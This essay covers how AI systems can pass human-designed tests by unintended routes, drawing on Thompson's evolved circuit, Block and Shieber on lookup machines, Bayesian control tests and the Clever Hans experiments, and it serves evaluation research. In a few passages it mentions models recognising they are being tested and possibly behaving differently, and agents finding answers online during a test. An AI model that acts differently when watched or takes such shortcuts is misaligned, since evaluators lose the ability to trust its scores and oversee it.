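# When an AI passes a human-designed test by a route no human would use

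## What a test score is taken to show

Developers, governments and researchers judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mainly by scoring it on exam questions, puzzles or practical tasks. Anyone who writes such a test has some idea of how a successful test-taker will pass it, for example that a pupil will do the sum or a driver will look in the mirror. This expected process is the intended route. An AI system may reach the same answers by a different route, and the score alone does not show which one it took. Evaluators have to find out, because the system's behaviour after the test depends on the route it uses.

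The problem is older than today's AI models. It appeared in a 1996 electronic circuit that was small enough for one engineer to take apart.

### A circuit that told two tones apart

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1 kilohertz (a thousand cycles a second) from one of 10 kilohertz. It was to output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he obtained such a circuit without designing it.

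Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits into its memory. He worked with a corner of 100 components, or cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure, and started from 50 random strings. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by how far its average output differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer filled the other 49 places by recombining the bits of parent strings, favoring high scorers, and flipping two or three random bits in each new string. Engineers call this procedure a genetic algorithm.

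The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 3,500 the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and its last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

*Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) explains that a human engineer would have included a clock, a component that ticks at a fixed rate, and counted the ticks between one wave peak and the next. The low tone gives ten times as many ticks as the high one. Thompson deliberately left out the clock and allowed no parts outside the chip. Many people had thought the task impossible because each cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' cycles last about a hundred thousand times longer. Thompson told Davidson that he didn't have "the faintest idea" how the circuit worked.

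Thompson forced the cells, one after another, to a constant output and checked whether the circuit got worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the output. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Digital engineers follow strict rules to keep such stray physical effects out of their designs, but his genetic algorithm had no such rules and selected circuits only by their score.

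Then he loaded the best circuit onto a different region of the same chip, and its score fell by about 7%, although another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there. He also warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The best circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that occurred during the run. At 43 °C, and again at 23.5 °C, it gave the wrong voltage for a small part of the time on one of the two tones.

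The design also did not carry over to other chips of the same type, according to Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*. Chips of the same model differ slightly. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of one modern model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6%. Gordon and Bentley explain that conventional digital designs tolerate such differences because the manufacturer guarantees that every cell will behave as a logic gate within stated limits, and the designer relies only on that guarantee.

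A perfect score is stronger evidence that a circuit will work on other chips when a human engineer designed it, because other engineers know how people in their trade design circuits. The evolved circuit earned the same score but did not work on another chip.

The circuit's success was more than a fluke, though, because it gave the right steady output for tones that were not used to evolve it, including everything above 4.5 kilohertz and everything below 1.6. Gordon and Bentley report that when Thompson later resumed the evolutionary process on five chips at extremes of temperature and power supply, it produced some robustness in four cases out of five. The narrow conditions of the original test explain much of the fragility. Such surprises are common in the field. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' first-hand cases, including evolving programs that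 subverted their makers' intentions or exposed bugs in the code.

### Constructs, performance and competence

Psychologists use the term "construct" for an ability or disposition that a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct rather than something else.

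In a driving test, the construct is the ability to drive safely in ordinary traffic, for years, in the dark and the rain. The score is an examiner's list of faults from one short drive. A learner who has practised only on the streets around the test centre may pass and then struggle in the next town, and a good driver may fail from nerves. Psychologists would say that in both cases performance, what a test-taker does on the day, does not reflect competence, the underlying ability that the tester hopes to measure.

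A test can also miss an ability that the test-taker has. Melanie Mitchell gives two examples in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay drawn from her NeurIPS 2025 keynote. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later researchers argued that the infants do know, but forget to search or cannot yet coordinate the movements. In AI, Hu and Frank showed in 2024 that some small language models could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, judging by the probabilities they assigned to them, but did badly when asked to judge grammar explicitly.

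How much a score shows also depends on the claim it is used to support. The further the claim goes beyond what the test measures, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Its score reasonably supports the claim that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking.

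Psychologists routinely check whether scores on several tests of one construct rise and fall together (convergent validity) and whether they track tests of unrelated constructs less closely (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies this reasoning to the many collections of mathematics problems on which developers test models. The check is worth making, but it cannot show which route a model took, because the scores would also agree if one unintended method worked on all the collections.

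### What a human test assumes about the test-taker

A driving test can be short because all learners have certain things in common. None of them can memorise every junction in the country, they all watch the road with similar eyes, and someone who handles twenty junctions well will almost certainly handle the twenty-first. The test is valid partly because these things are true of people.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. They then train it further on example answers and on tasks for which a person or a program scores the result. The model answers a question by producing one token after another, and many current models write out long working before they give an answer. An agent is a model that software has connected to tools. The model writes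 a command, such as a web search or some code, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues until the task ends. Much of this training, like Thompson's procedure, rewards good output without specifying how to produce it.

The first assumption that fails for an AI is that the test-taker has a limited memory. The model's training text may contain the exam, a problem that researchers call contamination. Even if it doesn't, the model may assemble an answer from similar questions and answers in that text, which Mitchell, borrowing a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, calls approximate retrieval. A medical student has not read every question ever published on the subject, so examiners need not worry that the student passed a licensing exam this way.

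Testers also cannot assume that a model perceives a test as people do. People solve the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of abstract reasoning, by looking at grids of coloured squares. Testers have usually given models the same grids as arrays of digits, one digit for each colour, and in the ConceptARC study a model sometimes gave a rule about the digits.

Human exams also reflect how people work, often in details that go unnoticed. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers. The researchers also note that human exams rarely ask the same question in different wordings. This is seldom necessary when testing people, but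 small changes of wording can alter a model's answer.

These examples leave open whether the construct a test measures in people also applies to AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where the organisers asked participants how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. There was almost no consensus on how to define "reasoning" in an AI system, or on whether such systems have any core property that fits the word. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the organisers, thought it possible and perhaps likely that the traits behind a model's behaviour differ greatly from those behind a person's, even where the behaviour looks the same.

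### Four kinds of unexpected route

Unexpected routes differ in what they predict about the world outside the test, and it helps to keep four kinds apart.

| Route | Example | What to expect outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| A cue that gives the answer away | The horse Clever Hans "did sums" by reading his questioner's face | Failure wherever the cue is missing |
| A regularity confined to the test | A method that works only on small numbers passes an exam written for people without calculators | Success on similar questions, failure once the pattern breaks |
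| A sound unintended route | A pupil told to add the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one multiplies 50 by 101 | Continued success, sometimes beyond what the intended method could manage |
| Recognition of the test | A driver keeps to the speed limit while the examiner is in the car | The same ability, but possibly different behaviour |

Giveaway cues and confined regularities are both shortcuts, meaning unintended routes that work on the test's items but fail when conditions change. A memorised exam answer is also a shortcut, cued by the question's familiar wording. An evaluator who discovers a shortcut should rate the system's ability lower than the score suggests. Lowering the rating because of a sound unintended route would be a mistake, and a serious one if the ability is dangerous. A separate difficulty arises when the system recognises that it is being tested. The driver in the table can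 keep to the speed limit, so the test measures skill accurately but gives little evidence of habits, and a second test with another visible examiner would add almost nothing.

Some real cases fit more than one row. Thompson's circuit was sound with respect to new tones but relied on a confined regularity with respect to temperature. A route is therefore sound over a particular range of conditions, and an evaluator has to ask whether that range covers the conditions in which people will use the system.

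### How well AI benchmarks defend their scores

Most published AI scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. GSM8K, for example, uses grade-school mathematics word problems to measure multi-step reasoning, and gives a mark when the final answer is correct. Bean and colleagues examined how carefully the makers of such tests connect the score to what the test is meant to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts review those.

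Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure. Almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were of disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness", so only about two in five benchmarks had a stated and widely agreed definition. Just 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers could count even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared results.

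In 38.2% of the benchmarks, at least some questions came from human exams and other existing sources, so those questions may carry assumptions about human candidates. And 81.3% of the benchmarks marked at least some answers by exact match, which gives full credit for a right answer however it was reached.

The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

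## Arguments about what passing a test can prove

Philosophers were arguing about machines passing tests by unexpected routes long before any machine could pass a demanding one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the version now known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which.

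Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might fail because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing thought this objection very strong, but saw no need to worry about it if a machine could play the game well. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders could not explain how they worked because they had used largely experimental methods. Thompson's circuit and today's language models both fit that description.

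His remark deals with a machine that thinks in an unfamiliar way and fails the test, but a machine that passes without thinking at all is the harder case for an evaluator.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) described such a machine. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a large and clever team listing every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it repeats this process until the hour is up.

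Block imagined a machine that has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. He thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever remark in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the man is good at chess. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he called psychologism. If he is right, even a complete record of what a system would say in every situation could not settle whether it is intelligent.

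Block rules out at least one kind of process as intelligent, but he doesn't require any particular kind. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work by quite different mechanisms. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would, he thinks, be crude chauvinism. He admits that he cannot say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing.

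*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes this conclusion and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. On that view, a judge could in principle detect it from outside.

Block roughly estimated that the machine would need 10^1500 strings of sentences for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. To the objection that nobody could build something that large, he replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But evaluators want to know what a real system is probably doing, so it matters a great deal to them whether anyone could build the machine.

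### Why a long conversation rules out a lookup table

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, considers the question of size. He accepts that Block is right in principle but argues that a pass is still extremely strong evidence that the test-taker is not a machine of Block's kind.

He begins with the step from a sample to a general ability. Suppose that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it can respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge draws *k* conversations at random, and the system responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a system without the general capacity would do this well is less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

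Shieber then asks how much a machine would have to store to do this from memory. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of possible conversations. His generous upper limit for the storage capacity of the whole universe is 10^200 bits. Storing every possible conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, would use all of it, and people speak that many words in less than a minute. Raising the limit by a thousand orders of magnitude would increase that length only to about 800 words.

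*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for the time signals need to cross a memorising machine's enormous store, and calculates that no such machine could pass a test longer than about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

These numbers rule out a pure lookup table. They don't show that whatever passes is intelligent, and Shieber claims only that Block's objection fails. Block had also suggested a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program. That program imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Such a rule covers a huge number of inputs with almost no memory, so the storage limit does not rule out the hybrid. A language model is also far smaller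 than a table of all conversations, so it must generalise somehow, but Shieber's calculation cannot show how well or over what range.

### When the questions are few or public

Shieber's argument works only if the judge draws questions at random from all possible questions and keeps them secret until the test. For a fixed list of questions, the storage needed grows only in proportion to the length of the list. A thousand exam questions with their answers, at a thousand characters each, fill about a megabyte.

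Whether a test can rule out memorised answers depends partly on the range of possible questions. There are 8,100 ways to pair two-digit numbers, and a small table could hold all the sums. There are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, too many for any computer to store. Testers can therefore rule out memorised sums by picking twenty-digit additions at random, but not by using a few hundred published questions.

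Secrecy also matters to anyone who reads the results. Researchers who build conversational programs speak of a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the program handles well. The transcript looks as good as an honest one. Shieber infers that a Turing test gives proof only to the judge who ran it, since nobody else knows how the judge chose the questions. A reviewer pointed out that published science has the same weakness, and Shieber agreed that readers of science rely on failed replications and the occasional exposure of fraud. A benchmark score that a developer publishes for its own model needs similar checks.

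A program can also borrow someone else's intelligence without memorizing answers. Shieber gives a six-line program that needs almost no storage and passes two Turing tests at the same time by forwarding each judge's messages to the other, as Block's chess player did with moves. An agent that finds a person's answer on the web during a test is doing much the same thing, and making the test longer would not expose it.

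### What has to cause the score

Ruling out lookup tables removes one bad explanation of a score. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a psychology paper, gives a more general account of what makes a test valid. It requires that the attribute the test is meant to measure exists, and that differences in that attribute cause differences in the score.

The second condition requires more than correlation. In a primary school, shoe size predicts spelling fairly well because older children tend to have larger feet and spell better, but teaching a child to spell does not change their shoe size. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers who validate a test to study the processes by which the attribute affects the score. Many other test theorists treat validity as a property of a score's interpretation rather than of the test itself, which is closer to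 the approach of Salaudeen and colleagues. On either view, to predict results under new conditions, an evaluator still needs to know what causes the score.

The causal account also explains why a good test for people may be a poor one for models. On an unseen mathematics exam, differences in mathematical skill cause much of the variation in pupils' scores. If only some models have trained on the exam, differences in memorised text may cause much of the variation in the models' scores. Skill and memorisation can both affect scores at once, so the test's validity depends on how much each contributes.

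*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) turns a similar idea into a check that designers can make before they build a benchmark. Designers state the ability they claim to measure and the theory behind the claim, then work out what that theory would require of a system and its surroundings. They then ask whether the proposed test can distinguish a system with the required mechanism from one that merely produces the same results. The benchmark fails this check if a system without the mechanism could pass the test, or if the test could not single out a system that has it.

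Kalaitzidis applies the check to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for "autonomous learning", in which a system learns from the real world without engineers organising its training. They suggested comparing systems with people on the number of attempts needed to learn a new task, and with children on the hours of exposure needed to learn a language. Kalaitzidis objects that both measures record how fast a system learns, not how it learns, and that a system might match people because of what it had learned earlier. He proposes interrupting the feedback between the system's actions and its surroundings, since a system that really learns from feedback should then learn less well.

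The check is useful, but its standard is very high. If "could pass" covers every conceivable system, almost any test of behaviour fails the check, because Block's machine could pass it. The check also assumes that the claimed ability includes a particular mechanism. A developer who claims only that a robot will learn new household jobs quickly has made no claim about mechanism, and can answer that only speed matters. Kalaitzidis says that the check yields only candidate tests, which researchers must still try out, and that they should reject the method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions equally well.

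### How far a pass moves the odds

In practice an evaluator can settle for less. It is enough that the observed result is much more probable if the model took the intended route than if it took a shortcut. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result on the intended route ÷ probability of the result on the shortcut)

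In a hypothetical example, an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be using the intended route or a shortcut. A model on the intended route would pass the ordinary test with probability 0.90, and a model on the shortcut with probability 0.85. If the model passes, the odds in favour of the intended route become 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06 to 1, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about which route the model uses.

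The evaluator now gives the model a control version of the test, which closes the shortcut and leaves the intended route open. A model that uses the intended route passes with probability 0.85, and one that relies on the shortcut passes with probability 0.10, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model uses the intended route rather than the shortcut by 8.5.

| Results so far | Odds of intended route to shortcut | Probability of intended route |
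|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Passes ordinary test | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| Passes ordinary test and control | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Passes ordinary test, fails control | 0.18 to 1 | 15% |

The evaluator would need 39 passes in a row to reach 9 to 1 with ordinary tests alone, and each pass would have to count as fresh evidence.

That last condition, the independence assumption, means that for a model using a given route, the result of one test must not change the probability of passing the other. If the control reuses the original questions with the names changed, and the model has memorised both versions, a model that passes the first test is likely to pass the second even if it uses the shortcut. The evaluator then cannot simply multiply the two ratios. If the tests are identical and the model always gives the same answers, the second result adds no evidence.

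The evaluator needs separate evidence for the figure of 0.10, for example from running the control on a system known to use the shortcut. If such systems pass the control half the time, the final odds are only 1.8 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator has listed every route. Suppose the starting probabilities are 40% for the intended route, 40% for the known shortcut and 20% for a route nobody has thought of, which passes both tests as often as the intended one. After two passes, the intended route is still nine times as likely as the known shortcut, but its probability is only 62%. The unlisted route has risen from 20% to 31%, because the control made only the known shortcut less likely to pass. The unlisted route might be another shortcut or a sound method, and evaluators would have to design a different control to find out.

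Shieber's argument fits the same scheme. Block's machine would almost certainly pass a conversation test, so a pass doesn't help distinguish it from a thinking machine. Shieber shows that nobody could build Block's machine, which makes its starting probability practically zero.

### Whether the route must be humanlike

If a model passes the controls by a method that no person uses, some researchers would say it has the ability and others would hesitate. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think evaluators are often too quick to mark models down, and describe two biases.

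"Auxiliary oversight" is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested. Other demands of a test can hide an ability, as the explicit grammar questions in Hu and Frank's study can. In another case, researchers had found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

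A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", so a tester who stopped it early would have underrated it.

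The other bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that when a model succeeds, its solution cannot be general if it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A model that relied on a table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it could not handle new ones. A model that had learned a general procedure would be competent even if no person adds that way, and researchers have found unfamiliar methods of arithmetic inside trained networks. On this view, competence depends on how general and flexible the procedure is. This agrees with Block, who denied that the lookup machine was intelligent but accepted that the Martians could be.

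They consider the objection that human thought is the right standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human text. They accept human thought as a place to start looking. But if the definition of an ability includes the biological machinery that carries it out, no computer could ever have that ability, whatever it did, and no experiment could change the answer.

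Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors or "just" machines. The first dismissal confuses what a model was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, they point out, but nobody concludes that humans are "just next-child producers". Next-token prediction is also only the first stage of most models' training. They compare the second dismissal to the old habit of reserving emotion and self-awareness for people, which animal researchers gradually gave up as evidence accumulated.

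Hussain and colleagues add that a critic who suspects a model of merely memorising its answers should show how far it did so, and should bear in mind that people also use memory on tests of reasoning. None of this shows that any particular model can reason, and they say that they make no positive case. Their argument removes a bad reason for starting with a low probability that a model can reason. Animal psychologists have long had a rule that favours scepticism, Morgan's Canon, under which an animal should not be credited with a higher faculty when a lower one would explain what it does.

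A much stricter standard comes from NeuroAI, a field whose researchers use AI systems to model the brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model should match brains in its internal activity as well as its behaviour, because different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. No two brains respond identically, so they allow the model to differ from brains as much as brains differ from each other. For example, researchers might show the same images to several animals and the model, then measure how far each animal's neural activity differs from every other animal's and how far the model's activity differs from each animal's. The model passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets of distances.

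In one common set of recordings from a region of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects, models already agree with monkeys about 90% as well as monkeys agree with each other. They fall far short of that in a frontal region. The procedure is also weak when there are few animals. Three monkeys give only three distances between brains, so a test may find no difference even if one exists.

Feather and colleagues contradict Millière and Rathkopf less than it appears. Feather and colleagues ask whether a system is a good model of the brain, and they accept that the brain may not be the upper limit of intelligence. Performance far above the human level counts against a model in their test because it makes the model easy to tell from a person. That standard is reasonable for neuroscience but would be a strange way to decide whether a system can do mathematics or write a computer virus.

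A humanlike route has a practical advantage for evaluators because it is familiar. A human-designed circuit had the same advantage over Thompson's. A teacher who sees a child adding column by column expects forgotten carries and can set sums that test for them. Nobody has that experience with a model that adds in an unfamiliar way, so its evaluators have to try it on longer numbers and different layouts to find out where it stops working.

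## Control experiments on animals

Animal psychologists cannot ask their subjects how they solved a problem, so they rely on control conditions. The most famous example is the investigation of Clever Hans, in which no single experiment would have been enough to show how the horse solved problems.

### A horse that seemed to do sums

The horse Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who exhibited him in a Berlin courtyard. Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot, nodded or shook his head for yes and no, and fetched coloured cloths. He appeared to add, read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. A zoologist named Schillings got correct answers from Hans while von Osten was away, which made simple fraud unlikely.

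In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that they had found no tricks and no unintended signals of any familiar kind. Many people concluded that Hans could think. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, a member of the group, thought an unfamiliar kind of signal was still possible, perhaps a faint whisper through the nose, but he did not believe a horse could see a movement that a circus manager had missed.

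Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that autumn. Pfungst (1911) explains in *Clever Hans* why he began with questions whose answers nobody present knew. If Hans regularly answered these correctly, he had to be working the answers out himself. If he failed, his usual correct answers had to depend on something he got from the people around him, though the failure would not show what.

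| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word in a row | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both.

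Pfungst alternated blind trials with trials in which the questioner knew the answer. In one series with von Osten as questioner, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 when nobody had seen the card, and 8 when von Osten knew the number. For a 4, he tapped 8 in the blind trial and 4 in the other. If Hans had failed the blind trials because he was tired, he would also have failed the ordinary trials in between. Had Pfungst run all the blind trials together, a defender could have blamed the failures on tiredness or on the strange procedure upsetting the horse. Earlier visitors had tried single blind trials, but Pfungst thought Hans's failures in them proved little because they could be explained in the same ways.

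The calendar test was an exception. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out, Hans failed. From then on, Pfungst insisted that nobody present at a blind trial should know the answer.

### Finding the signal

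Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions spoken only inwardly, and he had experiments to support this theory. When he blocked the supposed sound, for example with ear-muffs, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he let the sound reach the horse's ear, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got right answers with the sound blocked, and even when he asked no question. Von Osten's control experiment had confirmed a false theory because he expected Hans to fail in the blocked condition and unknowingly passed that expectation on to the horse.

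Since Hans did not need the question, the signal had to reach him while he was tapping. Pfungst tested sight with blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the difference. Hans also strained and tore at his lines to see the questioner, and Pfungst separately counted 11 more trials in which he could not tell whether Hans had succeeded.

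This separate count also explains how earlier observers went wrong. Von Osten had at first supplied much smaller blinders, which stuck out from the horse's head. With these, Hans might have peered round the edge in 39 of 108 trials, and he got 72% of those right, compared with only 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly saw nothing. Anyone who combined the two groups, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans was right about half the time without seeing his questioner. A Berlin newspaper reported that he could still answer with blinders over his eyes.

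Pfungst was ready to test hearing, smell and touch too, but he found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned slightly forward to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements. People who got poor answers often jerked their heads too early or too late, or did not move at all. Pfungst could get answers with his back to the horse, although later accounts often say that Hans read faces.

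Some people doubted that the questioner's head moved before the horse stopped, since a questioner might relax on seeing the horse stop. Two observers therefore timed the movements with stop-watches, one watching the horse and the other the questioner. When Pfungst or Schillings asked the questions, the head moved first in most trials. The results for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, were much less clear. In Stumpf's first eight timings of him, the horse seemed to move first every time. Later series gave better support for the head moving first, and Pfungst blamed the early results on the observers' lack of practice. That is plausible, but the timings alone would have left doubt about von Osten.

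### Producing the answers at will

Pfungst removed the doubt by making the movements on purpose. If he stood upright, Hans did nothing, whatever the question. If he only lowered his head, Hans began to tap in 29 trials out of 30. He told the horse to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but held still until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Pfungst had at first seemed able to interrupt the horse by shouting, but once he learned to shout without moving, Hans took no notice.

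The same movements explained details that admirers had taken as signs of intelligence. Von Osten leaned further forward when the answer was a large number, and this made Hans tap faster, as if he knew that he had a long way to go. Pfungst could make the horse speed up by doing the same. Sometimes Hans seemed about to give one tap too many and then stop himself. Pfungst traced this to a head movement that came slightly late, when the hoof was already on its way down.

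Pfungst then took the horse's part himself. In a Berlin laboratory, 25 people who did not know the purpose of the experiment each thought of a number while Pfungst tapped with his hand and watched for the signal to stop. All but two made the same involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre. Pfungst had also got right answers from Hans before he noticed his own movements. These results make it plausible that von Osten was honest, and they explain why questioners' sincere denials were not evidence against a signal.

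Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count. His experiments show that Hans did not count to get his answers, but they are weaker evidence about what a horse could learn under different training. Hans had found a method that earned him bread and carrots for every kind of problem, so he had little reason to learn another. Pfungst wanted to run more tests, but he lost access to the horse after Stumpf published the results in December 1904.

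In *Did you ever hear the one about the horse that could count?*, Beran (2012) complains of papers in which one experimenter still sets up the choices, watches the animal choose and records the result. Some of these papers state that the experimenter looked straight ahead and gave no feedback. Beran replies that nobody can know this about themselves, and von Osten's case supports him, since von Osten cued his horse without realizing it.

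Beran also describes a 2011 study of dogs that sniff out drugs and explosives. When handlers wrongly believed that a place contained the target scent, they reported more alerts there. Since the handlers did the reporting, the errors could have come from the dogs, the handlers or both. Beran proposes dividing the work so that the person observing the animal does not know the right answer, and the person who knows the answer does not see the animal's response.

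### Animals that memorised the test

An animal can pass a test by an unintended route even when no human is asking the questions. In a matching-to-sample task, an apparatus shows an animal one picture, the sample, and then a row of pictures from which it must choose the same one. The animal is meant to compare the choices with the sample. But if a given row always has the same right answer, the animal can learn that answer and ignore the sample.

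Donald Farrer found in 1967 that three chimpanzees had passed a picture-matching test by memorising the answers. They scored over 90%, and they still chose correctly when he left out the sample they were supposed to match. Shuffling the order of the problems made no difference, but replacing the pictures with their mirror images lowered the scores. Later accounts disagree about how many problems the chimpanzees had learned. *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* (Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos, 1975) gives 24 and *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane and colleagues, 2025) gives 17, both few enough for a chimpanzee to memorise.

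Bruner and colleagues ran into the same problem while training monkeys for research on radiation. They repeatedly gave 21 monkeys the same 40 two-choice problems, with a weak electric shock for each wrong choice. They then ran trials without the sample picture, in which an animal that compares pictures can only guess. Eleven monkeys still scored well above chance, so they had memorised the problems. The other ten had learned to match. Both groups had needed about the same number of trials to reach good scores, so the researchers could not have distinguished them using the ordinary results.

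Memorising was more common when there were fewer problems. It disappeared when the researchers counterbalanced the problems, so that each picture in a pair was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, and appeared on the left as often as on the right. A monkey then had to look at the sample to know which picture to choose.

| Training problems | Monkeys that memorised |
|---|---|
| 10, repeated | 5 of 5 |
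| 20, repeated | 4 of 5 |
| 40, repeated | 11 of 21 |
| Fully counterbalanced, in random order | 0 of 13 |

The groups at the top of the table are small, and the researchers noted a weakness in the test. They shocked the monkeys for wrong choices even in trials without a sample, because the monkeys stopped working otherwise, and this could have taught them to memorise the problems. But many monkeys had already memorised the problems when the researchers first left out the sample.

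Monkeys can score very well on a matching task by memorising its displays. One monkey learned 200 problems with four choices each and scored 98% without seeing the samples, where guessing would give 25%. A human tester would be unlikely to suspect this, because few people would solve an easy matching task by memorising hundreds of displays. When training was only partly counterbalanced, some monkeys used both methods, matching where they had to and relying on memory elsewhere. An average score would not reveal this mixture, so an evaluator has to look at individual problems.

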